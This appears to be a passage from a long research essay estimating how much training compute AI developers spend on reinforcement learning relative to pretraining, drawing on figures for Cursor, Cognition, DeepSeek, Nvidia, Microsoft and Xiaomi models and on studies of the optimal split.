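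Either way, the 85% includes other training as well as RL. Creeta's wording covers both, and Composer 2.5 did have other training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Cursor followed its Composer 2 recipe, including further pretraining on code. Cursor's own post describes the optimiser it used for continued pretraining. Cursor also mixed on-policy distillation into the RL stage. When the model made a local mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

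RL may still have taken more than half of the total compute. If the base model accounts for 15%, RL's share would be half or less only if the rest of Cursor's own training took at least 35%. That is 2.3 times the compute used to pretrain the base model, which would be a remarkable amount for a stage meant to adapt an existing model to code.

Whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip time matters more. In the table below, all of Cursor's training counts as RL, and the two estimates of how much more chip time RL takes per FLOP are the same as before.

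| If the 85% measures | Cursor's share of total FLOP |
|---|---|
| FLOP | 85% |
| GPU-hours, with RL 2.3 times as slow per FLOP | 71% |
| GPU-hours, with RL 7.2 times as slow per FLOP | 44% |

A check on the number of tokens makes the first row look high. Moonshot pretrained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If that were all the pretraining in Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's 85% were FLOP spent entirely on RL at $8N$ per token, Cursor would have needed

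$$15.5 \text{ trillion} \times \frac{85}{15} \times \frac{6N}{8N} \approx 66 \text{ trillion RL tokens}$$

This is about 330 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each. Reflection AI generated over 100 million in about four weeks, so a well-equipped company could conceivably generate that many. Accounting for attention and discarded rollouts would also lower the estimate. But the graphic seems at least as likely to have measured GPU-hours or cost, and in that case the FLOP share could be close to half.

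More training improved the model. Creeta reports that Composer 2.5 scored 62 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Composer 2, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, scored 48. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 and made tasks harder during the run because the model had begun to solve most of them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better tasks.

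### SWE-2

With SWE-2, released in September 2026, Cognition went a step further and applied RL to a model that had already been through a lot of it. The starting model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. Cognition reports these scores:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
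| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 gained between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, its failure rate fell by more than a third, from 11.7% to 7.2%. Moonshot's RL had clearly not exhausted what the base model could learn. Some of the gain may come from data, since Cognition used three times as many RL environments as it did for its previous model.

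The results also suggest that Cognition's RL had limits. It brought SWE-2 close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and DeepSWE, but closed only about a sixth of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's advantage there could come from better pretraining or from more RL on similar tasks, and the scores alone don't show which.

Cognition's announcement reports the gains from RL but not how much compute the RL used. Even if the company published its own total, that figure would understate RL's share of SWE-2's training compute, because it would leave out the RL that Moonshot did for Kimi K3 and its specialists.

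### Why these shares don't carry over to large laboratories

Cursor and Cognition each started with a base model that another company had already paid to pretrain, so the amount of pretraining was fixed. Any increase in Cursor's RL budget therefore raised its RL share. A large laboratory pays for both stages and can move compute from RL to pretraining whenever it expects pretraining to bring more improvement. Cursor's 85% reflects how much it could spend after downloading the model, so it is weak evidence about the best way to divide a fixed budget.

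Post-training's share of the total also depends on how much compute the base model took to pretrain. By the 85% figure, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's pretraining. If a laboratory used the same amount on a base model that took ten times as much compute to pretrain, its post-training would be 36% of the total. Frontier laboratories may well use more compute for RL than Cursor, but they need to use far more to reach the same percentage.

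Cursor and Cognition also focus on coding, where tests can grade many tasks. AI labs sell general assistants, which rely more on broad knowledge from pretraining and have many uses that are harder to grade.

OpenAI was in a partly similar position while it was building on GPT-4o. It had already paid for the pretraining, so each new model needed only more post-training. A lab's RL share can therefore stay high for several releases, then fall when it pretrains a new base model.

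Cursor's experience does show that developers can usefully use more compute for post-training than a base model's pretraining took. It also shows why they might want to improve the base model itself. Rush writes in Cursor's *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss reliably led to a better agent after RL. A company limited to open models can improve its base only by training a finished model further.

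By May 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model with ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5, using Colossus 2, a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. Composer 2.5 was built on Kimi K2.5, but the two companies were training the new model from scratch, so its total would include their own pretraining. If Composer 2.5 took 100 units of compute, the new model would take 1,000. RL would need more than 500 of those units to be the majority, or about six times everything Cursor added to Kimi K2.5.

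## What RL share can be calculated from published technical reports?

Developers that release their models' parameters often publish training details such as token counts, batch sizes, GPU-hours and sometimes cost. These details are enough to estimate the ratio of RL to pretraining for the six models below. RL is well below pretraining in every case, but the ratio for a single model can differ about 40-fold depending on whether it is measured in FLOP or money.

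| Model | Date | Measure | Pretraining | RL | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, early estimate | January 2025 | FLOP | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 20% | Very low |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | GPU-hours | 2.67 million | 100,000 | 3.75% | High |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | FLOP | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $0.4$–$7 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.1–2.4% | Low |
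| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | FLOP | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | About $10^{23}$ | Under 1% | Medium |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | FLOP | About $10^{24}$ | Under $10^{20}$ | Under 0.01% | Medium |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | FLOP | $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.3% | Medium |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | Cost | $7–16 million | $0.85 million | 5–12% | Low |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | FLOP | $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.4% | Medium |
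| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | Cost | $12–39 million | $2.62 million | 7–22% | Low |

### Why the 20% estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was too high

An early Epoch AI estimate put RL for DeepSeek-R1 at $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and about 2 trillion generated tokens. That would be 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

A later paper, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, gives a much lower figure. Citing DeepSeek, it puts RL on R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. That percentage implies 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining, so it compares chip time rather than FLOP.

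DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak arithmetic rate, about $0.99 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips had run at that rate without a pause, they would have done

$$100{,}000 \times 3600 \times 0.99 \times 10^{15} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The early estimate is 1.7 times this maximum. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak, but to match the estimate the run would still have had to average 84% of that peak, far more than RL runs achieve. At 1–20% utilisation, which spans both of Denain and Wu's ranges for RL, R1-Zero's RL used 0.1–2.4% as many FLOP as pretraining.

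The error is probably in the number of rollouts. Epoch AI estimated that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek would have needed about 62,500 rollouts per step to reach 2 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Xiaomi generated per step in 2026.

The 100,000 hours cover R1-Zero only. DeepSeek trained R1 separately from the same base model, with its own supervised fine-tuning and RL, so R1's ratio could be higher or lower. Even if R1-Zero's hours counted towards R1, the other stages would have had to use another 430,000 GPU-hours, over four times what R1-Zero used, to bring the total to 20% of pretraining.

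The correction also lowers the estimate of RL's share for OpenAI's o3. If o1 had a ratio of 3.75% and o3 used ten times as much RL on the same base, RL would account for 27% of o3's GPU-hours and probably less of its FLOP. The 20% estimate implied a majority. So R1 no longer gives much reason to think that RL had passed half of training compute by early 2025.

### Two models that learned from other models' reasoning

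Nvidia used more GPU-hours for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra than DeepSeek did on R1-Zero, but its RL compute was far smaller relative to pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, which at 30% utilisation is about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to pretrain, about 13 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. RL compute was therefore about 0.4% of pretraining compute. The true figure could be higher because Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit precision, but it is more likely lower because 30% is a generous utilisation for RL.

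The ratio for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is smaller still. Its RL ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per rollout, a length Epoch AI read off a chart, that is

$$90 \times 64 \times 8 \times 10{,}000 \approx 460 \text{ million tokens}$$

The model has 14 billion parameters, so training on those tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP at $6N$ per token. Epoch AI's count leaves out generation, which would raise the total to about $5 \times 10^{19}$. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through a reference model, which would add another $2N$ per token. None of these choices brings the ratio near 0.01%. The whole run contained 46,080 rollouts, fewer than Xiaomi generated in two steps.

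Both models had already learned from other reasoning models before RL began. Nvidia's fine-tuning data included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's included reasoning from o3-mini. A model that imitates a worked solution learns from every token and doesn't have to generate failed attempts. It then starts RL able to reason at length, so a short run can be enough to improve it. The compute used for the teacher model's RL is counted only in the teacher's training total.

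This explains Phi-4-reasoning's low ratio better than Llama-Nemotron Ultra's, which is due more to the size of the base model. Pretraining that model took roughly 28–37 million GPU-hours at 30–40% utilisation, so RL would still be below 1% of pretraining even after adding all of R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours to Nvidia's 140,000.

### How many tokens MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL used

Xiaomi published more about its RL than any of these developers, and showed the runs live on a public dashboard. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports that the dashboard's figures came directly from the training logs and included rollout counts, step timing and running costs.

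The 30 steps in Xiaomi's published timeline were the whole run. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Pro and Flash each ran for 30 steps and about 750,000 rollouts in under six days, costing about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. These figures match Xiaomi's technical report, which gives 25,088 rollouts per step and a total RL cost of $2.6 million for Pro.

The number of tokens is less certain. Multiplying 30 steps by the report's 2.7–3.7 billion tokens per step gives 81–111 billion. But the dashboard showed fewer tokens early in the run, according to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026).

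| Run | Steps | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, partway | 12 | 25.1 billion | $806,349 |
| Pro, finished | 30 | About 82 billion (estimate) | $2.62 million |
| Flash, partway | 17 | 40.5 billion | $354,499 |
| Flash, finished | 30 | About 97 billion (estimate) | $0.85 million |

Pro averaged 2.1 billion tokens per step over its first 12 steps, which is below the range in Xiaomi's report. The average cost of a step then rose from $67,000 over the first 12 to $101,000 over the last 18, probably in large part because rollouts grew longer. The estimates in the table assume that tokens rose in proportion to cost, which gives Pro an average of 2.7 billion per step over the whole run, at the bottom of Xiaomi's range.

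At $8N$ per token, Pro's 82 billion tokens took about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP:

$$8 \times 42 \times 10^9 \times 82 \times 10^9 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{22}$$

Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so RL used 0.36% as much compute as pretraining. The average rollout was about 108,000 tokens long, and attention over contexts of that length raises the ratio to roughly 0.55%. Including discarded groups, rebuilt caches and grading could bring it to perhaps 1%. Without these adjustments, the highest RL token count, 111 billion, gives a ratio of only 0.5%.

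Flash has a slightly lower ratio, 0.27%, even though its RL used more tokens, because Xiaomi pretrained it on 48 trillion tokens.

### What would pretraining have cost?

The technical report gives a cost for RL but not for pretraining, and does not specify the chips. If Pro was pretrained on H100s at 25% utilisation, rented for $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have taken 8.5 million GPU-hours and cost $17 million. RL would then have cost 15% as much as pretraining, or 13% of their combined cost.

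That comparison could be unfair if Xiaomi valued its RL chips at a different hourly rate. 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) reports about 4,000 GPUs. If all of them were used for Pro for six days, they supplied 576,000 GPU-hours, and $2.62 million works out to about $4.55 per GPU-hour. The rate would be higher if the run was shorter or shared those GPUs with Flash. The table below therefore prices pretraining in several ways, including at $4.55 an hour on the B300. Reflection AI averaged 18% utilisation on this newer Nvidia chip when pretraining Beam.

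| Assumed chip and utilisation | Price per GPU-hour | Pretraining cost | RL cost as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 35% | $2 | $12 million | 22% |
| H100, 25% | $2 | $17 million | 15% |
| H100, 15% | $2 | $28 million | 9% |
| B300, 18% | $4.55 | $24 million | 11% |
| H100, 25% | $4.55 | $39 million | 7% |

On any of these assumptions, Xiaomi's RL was much closer to matching pretraining in cost than in FLOP. At the run's average of about $87,000 per step, RL would match the $12–39 million cost of pretraining after 140 to 440 steps. Matching it in FLOP would take over 8,000 steps by the simple $8N$ count. Xiaomi completed 30 steps in under six days, so at that pace RL would match pretraining in cost within weeks or a few months.

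### Why RL cost so much more per FLOP

For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the middle estimate of the cost ratio is about 40 times the FLOP ratio. Slow text generation explains only part of this difference, because learning from the rollouts was also expensive.

Xiaomi spent 43.5% of its RL budget on the learning stage, or about $14 per million tokens. Pretraining costs about $0.57 per million tokens at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. The learning stage therefore cost about 25 times as much per token as pretraining, although both do the same $6N$ of arithmetic per token, apart from attention.

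A higher hourly price could account for a factor of 2.3, if Xiaomi paid $4.55 an hour for RL and $2 for pretraining. Long contexts could account for another factor of 2.7, the amount by which utilisation fell between Beam's pretraining and its mid-training with 512,000-token contexts. MiMo's average rollout was much shorter, but some contexts could reach a million tokens. Together, these factors would explain about a sixfold difference, leaving a factor of four unexplained.

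Idle chips probably explain some of the rest. In asynchronous RL, the chips assigned to learning sit idle if rollouts arrive too slowly. Xiaomi also had to restart Pro when its grader became unreachable after step 14, and both runs had GPU failures. If the bill includes this lost time, that time raises the cost per token without adding any FLOP.

Generating rollouts cost another $14 per million tokens. Xiaomi charges customers $0.87 per million output tokens and $0.435 per million input tokens, according to Franzen, and much of an agentic rollout is input. Xiaomi might sell tokens below cost, but a gap this large suggests that its RL chips were often idle or processed many tokens that weren't counted as training tokens, such as discarded rollouts and text the model had to reprocess. If uncounted tokens explain much of the gap, the FLOP ratio is too low.

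If the run used 576,000 H100-hours, the FLOP counted so far, including attention, would be about 2% of the chips' peak output. On B300s, it would be about 1%. Both figures are near the bottom of the lower range that Denain and Wu give for RL.

Another large run was apparently just as inefficient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a 100,000 GPU-hour RL run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps on Nvidia GB200 chips. The paper's standard setup generates 768 rollouts per step, each limited to 16,384 tokens. Even if every rollout had reached that limit, the run would have taken only about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, at $8N$ FLOP per token. At the peak rate that Reflection AI gives for the similar B300, the chips could have done over 100 times as much computation in those GPU-hours. Utilisation would still be under 2% with batches 2.5 times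 as large, a size also tested in the paper.

If R1-Zero's run had 2% utilisation, RL would have used about 0.24% as many FLOP as pretraining, even though it took 3.75% as many GPU-hours. That FLOP ratio is near the bottom of the range in the main table.

### Training stages missing from MiMo's ratio

Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, which Xiaomi did before RL, probably improved MiMo-V2.6-Pro more than RL did. The previous version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The new version scored 58.4 before RL and 72.6 after it. According to 新智元, both versions used the same pretrained base model, so the gain before RL did not come from pretraining.

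Those stages could also have taken more FLOP than RL, so RL might not even be the second-largest stage. Xiaomi gives no token count for mid-training, but by the simple formulas, mid-training on 110 billion tokens would take as many FLOP as Pro's entire RL run. Mid-training on a trillion tokens, a thirtieth of what Xiaomi used for pretraining, would take about nine times as many FLOP as RL.

After RL, Xiaomi used on-policy distillation to combine skills from several teacher models. It trained some of these teachers with RL and others on synthetic examples. The $2.62 million covers only the 30-step run. A full count would add the distillation as post-training, and might add any separate RL for the teachers, depending on whether that RL is counted as part of training the final model.

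Including the missing mid-training compute would reduce RL's share of the total without changing the RL-to-pretraining ratio. Including the additional RL for the teachers would increase both. Leaving out these stages could therefore make RL's share look too large or too small.

The final training run does not include experiments. Xiaomi ran Pro for at least 20 RL steps with and without changes to the router, the part of the model that chooses which experts process each token. At the final run's prices and batch size, 20 steps would cost about $1.6 million, so an experiment that settled one design choice may have cost more than half as much as the final RL run.

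### Has RL's share risen?

RL spending has grown in absolute terms. R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $200,000 at $2 an hour, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL cost 13 times as much. MiMo's pretraining used only 2.5 times as many FLOP as R1-Zero's. RL's cost therefore rose from 3.75% of pretraining's to between 7% and 22%, assuming an hour of chip time cost the same in DeepSeek's pretraining and RL.

The table shows no clear trend in RL's share of training FLOP. R1-Zero's range of 0.1–2.4% includes every plausible value for MiMo. This is compatible with the rise in cost, because long agentic rollouts take more chip time per FLOP. The move from short answers to days of agent work may have greatly increased RL's share of training cost while its share of FLOP stayed tiny.

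But even the rise in the ratio could come from the choice of models. If DeepSeek had used Nvidia's 140,000 GPU-hours of RL on DeepSeek-V3, the ratio would have been 5.2%, and if Nvidia had used DeepSeek's 100,000 GPU-hours on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, it would have been about 0.3%. Changing the base model can therefore change the ratio more than tenfold, compared with an apparent two- to sixfold increase from R1-Zero to MiMo. The increase also looks smoother without Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning, which were left out because they learned from other models.

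Some RL runs in late 2026 were larger than the ones for these models. 新智元 reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo team, said in September that V2.6 was probably the largest single RL run for an open model so far. Within two months, Reflection AI described a run for Beam with over 100 million rollouts, more than 130 times as many as Xiaomi generated for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If rollouts in a run of that size averaged 10,000 tokens, they would contain about a trillion tokens. For a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, the FLOP ratio would then be 4.4%, about 12 times that of MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

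## What division between pretraining and reinforcement learning gives the best model?

Published ratios show how developers have divided their compute, but not whether they divided it well. Xiaomi's RL used at most about 1% as many FLOP as its pretraining, but we can't tell from that alone whether more RL and less pretraining would have produced a better model. A few studies have tried to work out the best division, mostly with very small models.

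### The equal-returns rule

For a fixed compute budget, the best division between pretraining and reinforcement learning is the one where an extra unit of compute would improve the final model equally in either stage. If it would help more in one stage, moving compute there from the other would produce a better model.

In the simplest case, every tenfold increase in a stage's compute adds a fixed number of points to the model's score. If $C_p$ is pretraining compute and $C_r$ is RL compute, the score is

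$$S = a\log C_p + b\log C_r$$

One more unit of pretraining then gains an amount proportional to $a/C_p$, and one more unit of RL gains an amount proportional to $b/C_r$. Setting these equal gives $C_r/C_p = b/a$, so the best RL share is

$$\frac{C_r}{C_p+C_r} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The best split does not depend on the size of the budget. If ten times more pretraining adds 8 points and ten times more RL adds 2, RL should get 20% of the budget, whether that budget is $1 million or $1 billion. RL should get the majority only if ten times more RL adds more points than ten times more pretraining ($b > a$). The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that returns to RL are low, which would make $b$ small.

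In this model, the best RL share also doesn't depend on how much compute each rollout takes. Suppose each rollout takes ten times as much compute and the LLM learns as much from it as before. The whole RL curve moves down by $b$ points, but a tenfold increase in RL compute still adds $b$ points, so the best share stays the same. Longer rollouts therefore justify a larger RL share only if they raise $b$, for example by letting the LLM train on tasks where RL can improve it more.

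The formula applies to whichever resource the developer is short of. If that resource is chip time, RL should get 20% of the GPU-hours in this example, which is only about 10% of the FLOP if each RL operation takes 2.3 times as long as one in pretraining.

Getting the division somewhat wrong lowers performance only slightly. A developer that gave RL 50% instead of 20% would lose about 0.8 points, as much as if it had wasted a little over a sixth of its budget. Companies could therefore stay quite far from the best division for years without noticing.

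For the best RL share to grow with the budget, returns to pretraining have to fall relative to returns to RL.

### RL has diminishing returns too

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that scores during RL follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the model's score near the start and $R_C$ is its score after $C$ units of RL compute. $A$ is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a higher $B$ or a lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ is more efficient, because it gets near its ceiling with less compute.

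With $B = 2$, close to the value for their final method, a model achieves 90% of its possible gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times. Going from ten to a hundred times $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds less than 1% of the possible gain. The constant $b$ in the simple model therefore describes only the middle of the curve.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts per problem. To check whether the curve could predict later results, they fitted it to the first half of a run and compared it with the second half. The method worked for runs of 16,000 GPU-hours and for one of 100,000.

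Methods differed in their ceilings as well as their efficiency. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because small rounding differences between generation and training had been distorting the updates. Replacing the loss function of DAPO, a popular RL method, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling considerably. Some methods that did best with little compute fell behind when given more.

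The team then combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time. Most variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency, so several improvements seem to fix overlapping problems. Longer rollouts did raise the ceiling. With a maximum length of 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score.

How a developer spends its RL compute also affects how soon returns fall. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They divided the total number of rollouts, $C$, into three factors:

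$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

As the compute budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. On problems that one model initially solved 30–60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and even 2,048 gave no further improvement. On problems the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was smaller, because very large numbers of rollouts used too much compute on problems the model still couldn't solve.

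The limit also depended on the number of training problems. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500 problems, it stopped improving at 256 rollouts, and the model overfit at 512. A developer that wants to use much more RL compute therefore needs more problems as well as more rollouts.

The best division within RL also depends on the grader. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found in small experiments that rewards were highest when about 72% of RL compute went to updates if a simple program graded the answers, but about 44% if a 7-billion-parameter model did. Grading with a model uses part of the RL budget. With either grader, accuracy on separate mathematics tests was often higher when more compute went to updates, so the best division also depends on which score the developer wants to raise.

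None of these three studies varied how much compute went into pretraining, so they can't show how to divide a budget between the two stages.

### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining and RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varies both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues used chess because even tiny models can learn it, which made it practical to train many of them.

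They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games from Lichess. Next, they fine-tuned models on examples of reasoning, each of which listed several possible continuations as chess moves, followed by the best one. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise. They did this for 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

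For each total compute budget, the best combination of pretraining and RL was the one with the highest pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle in one try. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best combination rose from 5% at smaller budgets to 32% at larger ones. At small budgets, the model had learned too little chess for RL to make up for less pretraining. As pretraining continued, it helped less, and RL became a better use of additional compute.

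Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to all 36 runs:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is pass@1 after RL, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is RL compute. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

The first term, $f(L)$, is the score the model would reach with that reference amount. It depends only on pretraining loss, $L$, and rises as loss falls. In the fit, lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the predicted score on medium-difficulty puzzles from 24% to 30%.

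The second term adds points if the model gets more RL than the reference amount and subtracts points if it gets less. Its slope, $g(N,T)$, is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times more pretraining tokens raise this slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on which model size is left out of the fit. Ten times more parameters raise it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The formula works like the simple logarithmic model, except that $a$ and $b$ change with scale. As pretraining grows, loss approaches a floor, so the return to more pretraining falls, while the return to RL rises. At the budgets studied, both changes increase the optimal share of compute for RL.

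Shen and colleagues used the formula to predict scores for models of up to 2 billion parameters at budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, trying about 400 ways of dividing each budget. At the budget where each model size first became the best choice, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. At a 28% share, RL uses 39% as many FLOP as the rest of training, a ratio far above those of the open models with public training details.

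### How much does the chess result tell us about large models?

The chess result is good evidence that the best RL share can rise with the budget, but much weaker evidence about what that share should be for a large language model or whether it would ever pass 50%.

The largest budget in the calculation is $10^{21}$ FLOP, while the largest language models use about $10^{26}$, 100,000 times as much. The formula becomes less accurate even within the range of the experiments. When the team predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times the error for the other sizes. The team describes the formula as a local approximation and warns against applying its numbers to language models.

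The formula also can't show whether RL should eventually get most of the compute. Its first term has a maximum because loss can't fall below its floor, but more pretraining keeps making the RL slope steeper, so both stages keep adding points without limit. At very large budgets, the formula would split compute about equally between them and predict scores above 100%. If Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid replaced the straight line, returns to RL would eventually fall, and RL's best share might stop rising or decline.

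The increase from 5% to 32% comes from actual runs, so it doesn't depend on the formula. But those runs used a model fixed at 20 million parameters, and a model that small soon stops gaining much from more pretraining. A developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model. The increase from 20% to 28%, which accounts for this, is much smaller.

The best RL share also depends on what the developer wants from the model. RL raised pass@1 at every model size. For the larger models, pass@16, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in sixteen tries, barely changed during RL and sometimes fell. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. If users can run a model many times and check the answers, as with some coding and mathematics problems, the best RL share may be lower than the share that maximizes pass@1.

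Shen and colleagues measured compute in FLOP, which doesn't show how slowly RL runs. They report that 2,000 RL steps on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200. Even if every rollout had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the chips would have run at about 1% of their peak rate. Models this small also use chips inefficiently in pretraining, so the 1% figure doesn't show how much slower RL was than pretraining.

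For a larger model, giving RL 28% of FLOP could take 47% of GPU-hours if each RL operation takes 2.3 times as long as a pretraining operation, or 74% if it takes 7.2 times as long. If the developer is short of chip time, the logarithmic rule would instead keep RL at about 28% of GPU-hours, which would be 5–14% of FLOP.

Chess rollouts are also short compared with the 110,000 to 150,000 tokens that Xiaomi's agents averaged, and the models never had to use tools or work for hours. RL mostly taught them to consider more moves at each point rather than to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. If RL is more useful for long tasks than for short ones, the chess results would understate the best share of training compute to spend on RL.

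The team tested part of the formula on ordinary text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mostly on mathematics, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and ran RL on them. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. These results support the link between the two stages, but the team didn't use the runs to look for the best way to divide a compute budget between them.

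### Better pretraining makes RL more productive

Other studies find that RL works better on a better pretrained model. Cursor tested this before training Composer 2. It continued pretraining a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL run. Versions with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after it. The test covered only three versions and one length of RL run, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL.

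Larger models can also need less RL compute to reach a given score. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. The larger model would have taken more compute to pretrain, so it is unclear how much compute was saved in total, if any.

The content of the pretraining data can matter more than the size of the model for how much RL improves it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on versions saved along the way. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematics and reasoning made the gain from RL on competition problems much larger. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead raised scores both before and after RL, but the gain from RL stayed about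 the same.

Bansal and colleagues also found that RL can help after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. At that stage, it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs didn't improve. They trained every version until it stopped improving and didn't compare versions with the same total compute, so this result doesn't mean that developers should stop pretraining early.

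A model may need only a little relevant pretraining before RL can build on it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different stories. When 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data used a particular kind of story, RL failed to teach the model to solve harder problems of that kind. RL succeeded when the share was 1%, even though those examples were all very simple.

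It is tempting to conclude that RL's share should rise as pretraining improves. But if pretraining makes RL more valuable, RL makes pretraining more valuable too. We can add this to the simple model with a third term:

$$S = a\log C_p + b\log C_r + c\,\log C_p\,\log C_r$$

The equal-returns rule now gives

$$\frac{C_r}{C_p} = \frac{b + c\log C_p}{a + c\log C_r}$$

As the budget grows, the terms with $c$ outweigh $a$ and $b$, and the ratio approaches 1. If RL starts with less than half of the compute, its best share rises towards 50% but never reaches it. RL would get most of the compute only if returns to pretraining leveled off sooner than returns to RL, or if RL were more productive to begin with.

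### Does RL create new abilities or sharpen existing ones?

How much RL can add depends partly on whether it teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. If it only makes them more reliable, pretraining sets the limit on what they can do, and returns to RL should fall once they are reliable.

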